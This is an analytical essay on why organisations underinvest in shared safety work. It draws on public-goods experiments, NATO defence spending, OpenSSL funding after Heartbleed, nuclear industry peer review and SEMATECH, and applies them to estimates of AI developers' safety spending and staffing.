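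A developer that spends heavily on safety and says so publicly makes its rivals look careless. They could match it or try to discredit it, so giving AI companies more ways to penalise each other would not necessarily make them contribute more. Limiting penalties to organisations that had broken a standard set beforehand would help, but the players in these experiments faced no such limit.

### A joint target and a possible disaster

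The games so far involve no disaster, and each additional token is worth the same as the last. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski et al., 2008) describes a game that is closer to preparing for a catastrophe. Six students each received €40, and in each of ten rounds they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept the money they had not contributed. Otherwise, they lost all of it with a probability they knew in advance.

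When the chance of loss was 90 per cent, five of ten groups reached the target. At 50 per cent one group did, and at 10 per cent none did.

The failures at low risk were not necessarily caused by free-riding. A player who pays a fair share of €20 keeps €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody pays in the low-risk game, each player has a 90 per cent chance of keeping €40, which is worth €36 on average, so the group is better off ignoring the target. At a 50 per cent risk the two options are worth the same, and at a 90 per cent risk paying nothing is worth only €4. Half of the groups in the high-risk game still missed the target, although every player had good reason to reach it.

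Convincing the leaders of AI companies that the danger is serious may be necessary to get them to contribute, but these results suggest it won't always be enough. The players in the high-risk game knew exactly how large the risk was, because the experimenters had told them.

### When nobody knows how much is enough

People can also be uncertain about how much damage a disaster would do and how much preparation would prevent it. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) compared the effects of these two kinds of uncertainty in an experiment with 400 German students in groups of ten. The instructions never mentioned the climate.

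Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Each contributed chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. In other games, the loss was a random amount between €10 and €20, the threshold was a random number between 100 and 200 chips, or both. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding.

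| What was uncertain | Average proposed target | Average total pledged | Average total contributed | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Damage | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Damage and threshold | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the damage made no significant difference. Groups with an uncertain threshold proposed higher targets but contributed only about half as much. Disaster was certain in 16 of these 20 groups and at least 80 per cent likely in the other four.

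Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and nine players have each contributed 15. If the tenth holds back one expensive chip, that player saves €1 but loses €15 because the group falls short. If the loss is instead uncertain, between €10 and €20, holding back the chip still costs at least €10, so the player doesn't need to know exactly how bad the disaster would be to see that contributing is better.

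If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip in that range reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the €0.05 payment, the chip is worth €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the whole group. The group should therefore keep buying chips at €1 each until it reaches 200, but no individual gains from buying one at that price. Samuelson's condition describes this gap between private and collective benefit. A known threshold closes the gap, because each player's last chip then decides whether everyone suffers the loss.

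Players also kept their promises more often when they knew the threshold. With a known threshold, 98 per cent contributed at least what they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82 per cent contributed less than they had pledged. Many said they had chosen their proposals to encourage others to contribute. Still, two broken promises caused both failures in the games where nothing was uncertain. A known threshold gives everyone a strong reason to cooperate, but one player who doesn't can still make the group fail.

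#### How much uncertainty is too much

Cooperation doesn't decline steadily as the threshold becomes less certain. If the possible thresholds cover a range of *R* chips, one more chip within the range is worth

15/*R* + 0.05

euros to its buyer. This is at least the €1 price only if *R* is no more than about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with five levels of uncertainty, each centred on 150 chips.

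| Possible thresholds | Value to the buyer of an expensive chip within the range | Players who kept their pledges | Result in ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 only | €15.05 for the decisive chip | 98% | Eight avoided disaster |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 80% | Four were certain to avoid it; six had at least a 30% chance |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 55% | All suffered disaster |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 46% | All suffered disaster |
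| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 18% | One had a 7% chance of avoiding it |

Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 was enough to cause total failure. If this applied to AI, research that slightly reduced uncertainty about how much safety work was needed might not change behaviour until the uncertainty fell below a similar threshold.

The line also depends on the size of the loss. If each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, a chip would be worth €1.55 to its buyer even with thresholds from 100 to 200, and full preparation would again be stable if everyone expected it. So a huge potential loss could make up for a lot of uncertainty. This is some reason for hope, because the losses from a catastrophe caused by superintelligence could far exceed the cost of any safeguard. But a company can lose no more than its own value, however much everyone else loses. Nobody knows how much alignment research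 is enough, even to within a factor of ten, and there may not be a sharp threshold.

A government could create a known threshold by law, for example by requiring every new model to pass a specified set of tests. Developers would then know how much work they had to do to comply, but not how much would make the model safe. Barrett and Dannenberg make a related point about climate negotiators, who wanted scientists to set the limit because a limit chosen by politicians would not have been credible.

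### Warnings that come late

In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell studied what happens when players learn more during the game. They recruited 750 adults online, with an average age of about 40, and put them in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. Players saw one another's contributions after every round. If the group missed the threshold, everyone lost 90 per cent of their remaining tokens.

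When groups knew that the threshold was 100 tokens, half of their money, all 25 reached it. When the threshold could be anywhere from 50 to 150, 80 per cent of groups contributed at least 100. Uncertainty did much less harm here than in the one-shot games, perhaps because the range was less demanding and players could adjust to each other as they went.

Groups can fail to reach a known threshold when they must contribute a large share of their money. When groups knew the threshold was 150, which required three-quarters of their money, only 64 per cent reached it. When they knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, 28 per cent contributed 150.

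In two other versions, players began with the range of 50 to 150 and learned halfway through that the threshold was higher. When they were told that it was between 135 and 165, 28 per cent of groups reached 150 tokens. When they were given a narrower range of 145 to 155, only 36 per cent did, which was not statistically significantly different from the share among groups that had faced the uncertain higher threshold from the start. Players responded to the warnings by contributing much more in the second half, but they had little room to catch up. A group that had contributed 60 tokens by the time of the warning, about what the theory recommended for the old range, needed another 90 to reach 150, and the rules allowed at most 100 more.

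AI developers could face the same difficulty if they put off the slow work and a test then showed that a new model was much harder to control than expected.

The players made non-binding pledges before the first round and again halfway through the game. The first pledges were a poor guide to what groups eventually contributed, but the second were generally reliable. Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that countries should update their climate commitments when they receive an early warning. AI companies could likewise update their commitments when new test results appear, though this might make the commitments more accurate without making them larger.

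### Waiting for one volunteer

In Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma, theory predicts that individuals volunteer less often in larger groups and that larger groups are more likely to have no volunteer. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested this with groups of different sizes. Individuals did volunteer less often in larger groups, but contrary to the second prediction, larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer.

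Their explanation is that people usually pick the option that pays better, but make more mistakes when the two options are worth nearly the same. *Application*, an online chapter that reanalyses the data, fits a model of this kind. In the experiment, everyone received 1 if somebody volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did, and volunteering cost 0.2. The last column below follows from the fitted volunteering rates.

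| Group size | Chance that each player volunteers, in theory | Fitted to the data | Chance that nobody volunteers, in theory | With the fitted rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

Erratic choices pull everyone's volunteering rate towards 50 per cent. In a group of 12, this raises each player's rate from 12 to 20 per cent, which makes failure much less likely. In a group of two, it lowers each player's rate and makes failure more likely, because the theoretical rate is above 50 per cent. Alternatively, Ginzburg suggests that if volunteering takes some effort that may not succeed, such as remembering to act, a larger group can be either more or less likely to fail.

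*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) tested much larger groups, of up to about 100 people. Its 648 participants in Amsterdam and Valencia each made a single decision in a group of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. Everyone in a group received €10 if anyone volunteered, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. At the lower cost, 21 per cent of the players in a group of 103 volunteered, whereas theory predicted less than 1 per cent and an even chance that nobody would. About 22 people therefore paid €5 when one volunteer would have been enough. There was only one group of that size at each cost, so the evidence is thin, but this group doesn't seem to have been in danger of having no volunteer.

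The groups of three did much worse, with no volunteer in 33 per cent of them at the lower cost and 59 per cent at the higher cost. The number of frontier developers is closer to three than to 100, so they can't rely on being numerous enough for someone to volunteer. But unlike the participants in this experiment, they can talk to one another and act later if nobody acts at first.

#### Playing against the clock

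Kopányi-Peuker also describes two experiments in which players could choose when to volunteer. In one, Babcock and colleagues gave groups of three players two minutes, and the game ended as soon as one of them made an investment that benefited all three. About 84 per cent of groups succeeded, but in roughly two-thirds of those, nobody invested until the very last moment.

In Bilodeau and Slivinski's theory, a known deadline leads one player to volunteer immediately, but only if waiting makes the players worse off. The players in the experiment lost almost nothing by waiting two minutes, so they could safely hold out until the end. Postponing preparation for superintelligence is more dangerous because people don't know how much time is left.

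Otsubo and Rapoport, by contrast, found that people in groups of nine volunteered earlier than theory predicts. Long delays are therefore not inevitable, especially if people can see what they lose by waiting.

### From students to boards and governments

Nearly all the threshold experiments that Barrett and Dannenberg reviewed used students. A student makes a personal decision about a few euros, while a company's board decides how to spend other people's money, with advisers and a legal duty to the company. This difference probably matters more than the students' age, since the older adults recruited by Hurlstone and colleagues also cooperated less when a demanding threshold was uncertain.

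These experiments are most useful for comparing sets of rules. Barrett and Dannenberg randomly assigned similar people to known or uncertain thresholds, so the rules almost certainly caused the difference in behaviour. Boards and governments would face the same change in incentives, and might respond more strongly because they employ people to calculate what they stand to gain. But we can't estimate how many boards are conditional cooperators from the finding that half of 44 students were. The surplus of volunteers in large groups may also shrink when the decision-makers are more calculating and the cost is a billion dollars instead of €5.

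Delegation can change behaviour too. In *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015), groups of 18 players were divided into six "countries" of three, which had to reach a joint target to avoid a possible loss. When countries elected representatives to play for them, they tended to choose selfish ones, who steadily held back while fairer players made up most of the shortfall to save everyone's money. Investors might similarly prefer a chief executive who leaves expensive safety research to competitors. This can work as long as some competitors are willing to pay for the research, but it fails if every company chooses such an executive.

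Governments might cooperate where anonymous students fail to, because they deal with each other for decades, can inspect one another's work and can write agreements with penalties. But they also have to satisfy voters and legislators, who may refuse to pay for what a previous government promised.

None of these games includes a reward for getting ahead of the other players. A student who keeps more tokens ends up richer than the others, but doesn't take their customers or make it harder for them to contribute in the next round. The results are therefore a better guide to free-riding on research, testing and defences than to restraint in how fast AI is developed.

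## Cost sharing in other industries and alliances

Governments and companies have shared the cost of protection for decades. Four cases are well enough documented to compare: NATO's armed forces, the security of open-source software, nuclear safety and American chip research. None closely resembles preparation for superintelligence, but each shows who paid, who held back and what changed their behaviour.

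### NATO

NATO's 32 members promise to defend one another. If the alliance deters an attack, every member is safer, including those that spent little. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) applied Olson's theory of groups to NATO and predicted that countries with larger economies would spend a larger share of their income on defence. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product and Luxembourg, the smallest member in the data, spent 1.7 per cent. Across 14 members, there was a statistically significant rank correlation of 0.49 between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

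Portugal fitted the pattern worst. It had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7 per cent, the second-highest share. Olson and Zeckhauser noted that Portugal was fighting an independence movement in Angola, which had nothing to do with NATO. Leaving out Portugal raises the correlation to about 0.73.

Armed forces are therefore only partly a public good. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded from this that allies who distrust each other may contribute more, because each also wants forces for its own purposes. Later economists developed the idea by treating defence as a joint product, with some benefits for the whole alliance and others for the country that pays. E-IR, a website on international relations, summarises other objections to the claim that small allies exploit large ones. A dominant member gains influence over the rest, and a country with a large arms industry gets some of its money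 back as business. European governments have also pointed out that much American defence spending has little to do with Europe.

NATO members agreed in 2006 to a guideline of spending 2 per cent of GDP on defence, and renewed it in 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea. As the defence publisher Janes points out, members promised in 2014 only to "aim to move towards" 2 per cent within a decade, so any increase in spending as a share of GDP technically complied. According to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), three of the 27 members with armed forces met the guideline in 2014, and only seven of 29 did in 2022.

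After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, NATO's European members and Canada increased their defence spending faster. It rose by 54 per cent after inflation between 2022 and 2025, or more than 15 per cent a year, compared with 33 per cent over the previous eight years, or less than 4 per cent a year.

In 2025 NATO members set a target of spending 5 per cent of GDP by 2035, with 3.5 per cent for core defence and 1.5 per cent for related needs such as protecting infrastructure. Spain negotiated an exemption. Each government submits an annual plan for reaching the core target, and the alliance will review progress in 2029 (NATO, 2026).

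NATO announced in its annual report for 2025 that every ally had reached the old target of 2 per cent of GDP. A few months later, figures based on actual spending put Albania, Slovenia and the Czech Republic below it. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, also notes that the official figures don't cover the 1.5 per cent for related spending, which is easier to inflate.

The NATO countries that spend the largest share of GDP on defence are no longer the largest countries. Bayer (2026), in *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP*, reports estimates for 2026 of 5.33 per cent for Lithuania, 5.1 for Estonia, 4.92 for Latvia and 4.68 for Poland, compared with 3.17 for the United States and 2.22 for France. Olson and Zeckhauser allowed for this, since they expected a country on the enemy's border to value defence more than one further away. Size was a reasonable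 guide to a country's stake in 1964, but distance from Russia now seems to be a better one. The United States still pays the most in absolute terms, about 57 per cent of the total.

American pressure probably also contributed to the increase. In June 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that America's annual NATO dues would depend on other countries meeting their targets. According to CSIS, he may have meant NATO's common funds, which pay for its joint operations and command structure. A formula based on national income sets each member's share of those funds, and the American share was 14.9 per cent of about €4.6 billion in 2025. Withholding it would save the United States less than a thousandth of its defence budget and would not hurt the allies much. Hegseth's other announcement, a review of American forces in Europe, was the more serious threat. The effect of such threats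 is hard to separate from the effect of fear of Russia, but the Baltic states are already spending well above a target that isn't due until 2035, which suggests that fear of Russia matters more to them.

NATO members want their partners to be strong, whereas an AI developer may want its rivals to be careful but not successful. AI companies also have no agreed definition of safety spending. NATO's experience suggests that agreeing on one would only partly solve the problem, because NATO's definition of defence spending includes the pensions of retired soldiers, which do not help deter an attack.

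### OpenSSL and Heartbleed

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts internet traffic. By 2014 it ran on millions of servers and devices, and large companies relied on it to protect their customers' data. Yet the project had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations, according to *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry's collective response* by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software.

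On 7 April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious flaw that had been in OpenSSL's code for two years. Seventeen days later, the Linux Foundation announced a pooled fund, the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Thirteen companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook, each pledged $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million in total, as Digital Trends reported. Five more companies had joined by the end of May, when the Linux Foundation (2014) chose OpenSSL and two other projects for its first grants. eWEEK's *Linux Foundation's CII Funds Efforts to Prevent the Next Heartbleed* put the total raised by then at $5.4 million, which matches 18 pledges of the same size. The money was to pay for full-time developers, security audits and testing equipment.

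$100,000 a year is trivial for a company like Google, and any of the 13 could have paid for a full-time OpenSSL developer years earlier. "Sometimes it takes a crisis to do the right thing," said Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, in Internet News' *Linux Foundation Comes to the #Heartbleed Rescue* (2014). Any of the companies would probably have gained from hiring the developer, so the usual explanation, that each one's share of the benefit was too small to justify the cost, doesn't fit well. The volunteer's dilemma fits better, since each company could suppose that somebody else was looking after such an important project. Many executives may also not have known how little money it had. In that case they were free-riding without realising it, and publishing the project's accounts might have helped as much as appealing to their sense of duty.

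The pledges covered only three years, and nobody had to renew them. In 2020 the Linux Foundation merged the initiative into a broader body, the Open Source Security Foundation, so pooled funding continued in some form. But it didn't reach every neglected project. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, another piece of free software that volunteers maintained and much of the industry used.

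A similar fund could work for the cheaper parts of AI safety, such as open-source testing tools that several developers already use. It would be harder to run for alignment research, because nobody can list what work is needed to control a superintelligent system or what it would cost. After Heartbleed, the companies knew which software was weak and roughly what a few more engineers would cost. Even with OpenSSL, paying for the repair was not enough. CRN's *Heartbleed Prompts Open Source Donation From Cisco, Other Tech Giants* reported that manufacturers were still issuing updates for potentially millions of devices when the fund began.

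### Nuclear power

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its own plants. Every utility operating or building a nuclear plant had joined by the end of 1980, and by 1985 the institute had more than 400 employees and a budget of $44 million, according to the economists David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell.

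#### Peer review

The fullest description of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is in *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011), which considered whether the oil industry could copy it. INPO then covered 26 utilities and 104 reactors on a budget of $99 million. Each utility paid according to the number of reactors it owned, at a little under $1 million per reactor.

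A team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks at the plant and several more on preparation and review. INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5, which meant problems serious enough to shut it down.

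Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the 26 chief executives and showed them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain the grade at the meeting. INPO then helped weak plants improve, sometimes by borrowing staff from stronger ones.

Monitoring is itself a shared good, so companies have a reason to leave it to others, a problem called second-order free-riding. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) largely avoids it because every utility pays and because other organisations act on its findings. The industry's mutual insurer can see INPO's grades for each plant and charges lower premiums to the best ones. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and would probably lose its cover. INPO also tells the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, when it finds serious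 problems at a plant.

The utilities learned how much this mattered from the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO inspectors reported widespread safety problems from 1984 onwards. Some employees were sleeping on the job. When the owner, Philadelphia Electric, failed to fix the problems, the NRC ordered the plant to shut. INPO then gathered an industry panel that condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. Peer pressure contributed a lot to this outcome, but the NRC closed the plant.

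The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, called this self-regulation a surprising success. Since the 1980s, American plants have had far fewer emergency shutdowns and have exposed their workers to much less radiation. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but every plant belongs to it, so there is no comparison group. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent producers. INPO inspected reactors under both kinds of owner, so its inspections can't easily explain the improvement. A more likely reason is that independent producers lose more money when a plant has to stop.

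The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether INPO inspects some plants rigorously enough, and whether it can be impartial about the companies that fund it. The public can't check, because INPO keeps the plants' grades secret. The secrecy may be one reason utilities cooperate.

INPO's success could also weaken the public oversight it partly depends on. At an NRC conference in March 2026, the NRC's operations chief said the agency was considering ambitious changes to its oversight because the industry had performed well for so long (NRC, *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety*, 2026).

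#### Paying for another operator's accident

American reactor operators also share the cost of accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress first passed in 1957, each nuclear site carries $500 million of private insurance for harm to the public. If an accident costs more than that, every operator must help pay the rest. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the maximum charge at about $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or $15 billion in total. With the site's own insurance and a possible 5 per cent surcharge, about $16.3 billion is available.

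Suppose an accident at one reactor causes $5.25 billion of damage to the public. The insurance pays the first $500 million, and reactor owners pay the remaining $4.75 billion in equal shares of $50 million per reactor. A company with five reactors owes $250 million, whether the accident happened at its own plant or someone else's.

Each company therefore has a strong reason to care about its neighbours' safety. But the scheme also reduces what the company would owe for its own accident, from $4.75 billion to $250 million. On its own, this would encourage carelessness, although an operator that had an accident would still lose an expensive reactor. Mutual liability therefore needs to be combined with something like INPO's inspections. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear policy, argues that the utilities founded INPO because Three Mile Island made them realise they were insuring each other.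 This may have been part of the reason, but the accident cost the insurers only about $71 million, well within the plant's existing cover. The oil spill commission emphasises the industry's shared reputation, which depended on its worst operator.

No accident has yet been large enough to trigger the shared charge, so nobody knows how reliably operators would pay it. They could spread the payments over time, since the law limits the charge to $24.7 million per reactor each year. The total may also be too small to cover a major accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) compares it with the Fukushima disaster of 2011, in which three Japanese reactors released radiation and caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. Operators' liability for a similar American accident would stop at $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide who paid the rest.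 Critics of the act call this limit a subsidy.

Nuclear operators can inspect each other's plants without revealing much of commercial value. They run a small number of known designs at fixed sites, and a utility in Pennsylvania doesn't compete for customers with one in California. The oil spill commission doubted that oil companies could adopt the INPO model unchanged, because their technology varies more and they worry about exposing trade secrets to rivals and breaking competition law. All three concerns apply at least as strongly to AI developers, who would let competitors' employees examine their most valuable product. With only a handful of companies sharing liability, each would also pay a much larger part of any bill, and an accident caused by superintelligence might leave no one able to pay.

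### SEMATECH

American chipmakers lost a large part of the world market to Japanese companies in the early 1980s. In 1987, 14 of them formed SEMATECH, a consortium to research manufacturing methods. According to Reason's *Dram Scam* (1992), a critical magazine article, its members made 80 per cent of American semiconductor sales. The Defense Department matched their contributions with up to $100 million a year, which gave SEMATECH a budget of roughly $200 million.

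Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, describe how the members divided their half. Each paid 1 per cent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $20 million would therefore have paid 5 per cent of them, and one with sales of $3 billion only 0.5 per cent. This reverses the pattern Olson and Zeckhauser found in NATO. Cypress Semiconductor and other small companies stayed out, saying they couldn't afford the fees or spare their best engineers.

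Under SEMATECH's original rules, equipment makers could sell machines developed with its help only to members for the first year, and only members could license its knowledge for two years. Other companies objected, and SEMATECH suspended the equipment rule in late 1991, although members could still get new machines six to nine months early. Two members announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and a third followed a year later. The three companies complained that SEMATECH was giving too much money to equipment makers instead of developing its own manufacturing processes. The timing suggests they may also have left because a company could now get many of the benefits without paying.

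Irwin and Klenow asked whether SEMATECH led its members to do more research or less. Members might do more if the consortium committed them to research that each would otherwise have left to the others, or less if it saved them from all running the same experiments.

The possible saving is large. If 14 equal members each pay $1 and the government matches it, the consortium spends $28 on research. Even if each of those dollars is worth only a tenth as much to a member as a dollar spent on its own research, the member gets $2.80 worth of research for its $1. It can then cut its own research by $2.80 and know as much as before, while its total spending falls by $1.80. Irwin and Klenow point out that such an arrangement needs a minimum fee, because without one each member would contribute almost nothing and rely on the others' contributions.

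Irwin and Klenow (1996) compared members of Sematech, a research consortium, with other American chip companies. Using data on 71 firms from 1970 to 1993, they estimated that joining reduced members' total research spending by about $300 million a year. The reduction supports the idea that members were avoiding duplicate research. It also weakens the case for Sematech's public subsidy, because companies have a reason to share costs without it.

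The estimate is uncertain because the data covered only six of the 14 members and companies chose whether to join. The National Academies' *Securing the Future* (2003) describes the effect as small and only marginally significant. Irwin and Klenow also surveyed all past and present members. Of the five that answered, three said SEMATECH had not changed their research spending and two said it had allowed them to spend less.

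Research spending can fall because companies have stopped duplicating work or because they are free-riding. If five companies stop running the same $10 million test separately and pay for it once between them, they save $40 million and lose nothing. But if each stops doing research because it expects the other four to do it, the research doesn't get done. A fall in safety spending after AI developers pooled their research could have either cause. Some duplication is also useful in safety work, since a second team may find a danger that the first one missed.

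SEMATECH's members cooperated to make cheaper chips and win back customers from Japan. Intel believed the consortium had saved it $200 million to $300 million. Joint safety research would seldom bring AI developers such direct financial returns. If they formed a consortium to compete with a foreign rival, they might well prefer to work on capabilities.

### What the four cases have in common

| Case | Parties sharing the cost | Could others see who was shirking? | Harm or loss beforehand | Authority able to compel |
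|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | 32 governments | Yes, for core defence spending | Russia's attacks on Ukraine in 2014 and 2022 | None, though the United States can apply pressure |
| OpenSSL | 13 companies at first, out of a far larger number of users | Hardly, before Heartbleed | Heartbleed | None |
| Nuclear peer review | 26 utilities in 2010 | Yes, for other utilities and the insurer; no, for the public | Three Mile Island | The regulator can close a plant, and the insurer can withdraw cover |
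| SEMATECH | 14 companies, later 11 | Yes, for fees; less so for effort | Market share lost to Japan | None; members could leave with two years' notice |

Having few potential contributors did not guarantee cooperation. SEMATECH had fewer than any other case except OpenSSL's first backers, yet three of its members left, while every nuclear utility joined INPO. Making contributions visible was not enough either. NATO has published spending figures on a common definition since 1963, and half a century later nearly all its members were still spending less than their own guideline. The nuclear utilities' grades had more effect, probably because a bad one could cost a company money and get its chief executive fired. Four cases that differ in so many ways are too few to determine how much each factor contributed.

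These cases are also a biased sample. INPO and SEMATECH are well known because people regard them as successes, and writers looking for models tend to choose the same few. The oil spill commission describes several arrangements that went worse. In 2004 the American financial regulator started a voluntary programme that let large investment banks assess their own risks, then ended it as a failure four years later. Electric utilities persuaded the government to rely on their voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash, until a dam in Tennessee gave way in 2008 and released more than a billion gallons of it. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, oil companies promised substantial funds for research on cleaning up spills, then forgot the promise as memories of the accident faded. Disasters exposed these failures, and some other weak arrangements have presumably gone unnoticed because nothing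 has tested them yet.

In all four cases, the parties started or greatly increased their contributions after suffering harm or loss, or seeing it nearby. They could do so because the damage was limited. The nuclear industry survived Three Mile Island, and companies could repair their software after Heartbleed. Developers of superintelligence might get a similar warning from a smaller accident, but they can't count on one. The main exception is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed before the nuclear industry had suffered a major accident. But the Act was partly meant to persuade companies to build reactors, by limiting how much they would have to pay if an accident happened.

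## What AI developers and governments have paid for and promised

Unlike NATO's members, AI developers do not use a common definition when reporting their contributions. Each decides for itself what counts as safety work, so outsiders have to estimate contributions from staff numbers, publications and other company disclosures.

### Money, staff and publications

Nobody has a reliable figure for what the world spends on AI safety. *Safety Spending at Scale*, a page on an online wiki, roughly estimates $700 million to $1.25 billion a year, compared with more than $100 billion for making AI more capable. The same page cites another estimate of about $500 million. The total depends heavily on which work counts as safety. For example, stopping a chatbot from inventing legal citations may be included in one estimate and not in another, and that work mainly benefits the company's own customers.

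Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over five years, according to *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026). That averages $1.4 trillion a year, over 1,000 times the highest guess for safety spending. The ratio doesn't measure the shortfall, though, because Samuelson's condition depends on what another dollar of safety work would be worth to everyone. Much of the AI spending will buy buildings, chips and electricity to serve customers, and alignment research doesn't need to double whenever a company doubles its data centres.

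Staff numbers are a little firmer. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) made a rough count of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short commentary on the column, puts the total at about 373 of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4 per cent. OpenAI had roughly 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves about 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. Mentat complains that the count lacks a definition of safety work. For comparison, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted 604 people working full-time on technical AI safety worldwide, but it may have counted different kinds of work.

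The share of a company's staff who work on safety can also fall without anyone leaving the safety team. If 100 of its 2,000 employees work on safety and it hires 2,000 salespeople, the share drops from 5 per cent to 2.5. Something similar may be happening at Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that sales jobs had risen from 17 to 31 per cent of Anthropic's advertised openings and from 18 to 28 per cent of OpenAI's. As Epoch AI points out, advertised jobs show only which roles a company is trying to fill, so they are weak evidence of who already works there.

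Reorganisations make the counting harder. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged its safety and research departments in July 2026 as its head of safety left. The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Moving safety researchers into a larger department could give them more influence over how models are built or make it easier to give them other work, and outsiders can't tell which has happened from an organisation chart.

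In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used an AI model to classify the titles of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, up to 2025. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. But a commenter pointed out that the count left out a separate site where Anthropic puts many of its safety posts.

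A more serious problem is that developers keep most of their work on language models private. Suppose a company runs 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects, then publishes all of the safety projects and 10 of the capability projects. Half of its publications would be about safety, although only a tenth of its projects are.

Computing power might be a better measure, because safety researchers and product teams compete for it. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a snapshot of how it allocates its computing power, and suggested that other developers could publish the same measurements. OpenAI says its new monitoring of frontier models adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). That is a substantial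 safety tax, though the overhead could fall, as it did for Anthropic's classifiers.

### Pooled funds, public institutes and donors

AI developers have set up one shared fund like the one that followed Heartbleed. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. That October the Forum announced an AI Safety Fund for independent researchers, with more than $10 million from the four companies and several philanthropists. This is about twice what the software industry had raised by May 2014 for OpenSSL and other neglected projects, but the problem is much larger and less well defined.

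Governments have set up institutes that test models and pay for outside research. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a research fund of about £15 million whose backers included Canada's equivalent institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several charities. A single private donor can give as much. Open Philanthropy, an American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, announced in February 2025 that it expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over the next five months. There seems to be no reliable total for spending by either public institutes or philanthropies, and adding up announcements would count some money twice because funders contribute to each other's programmes.

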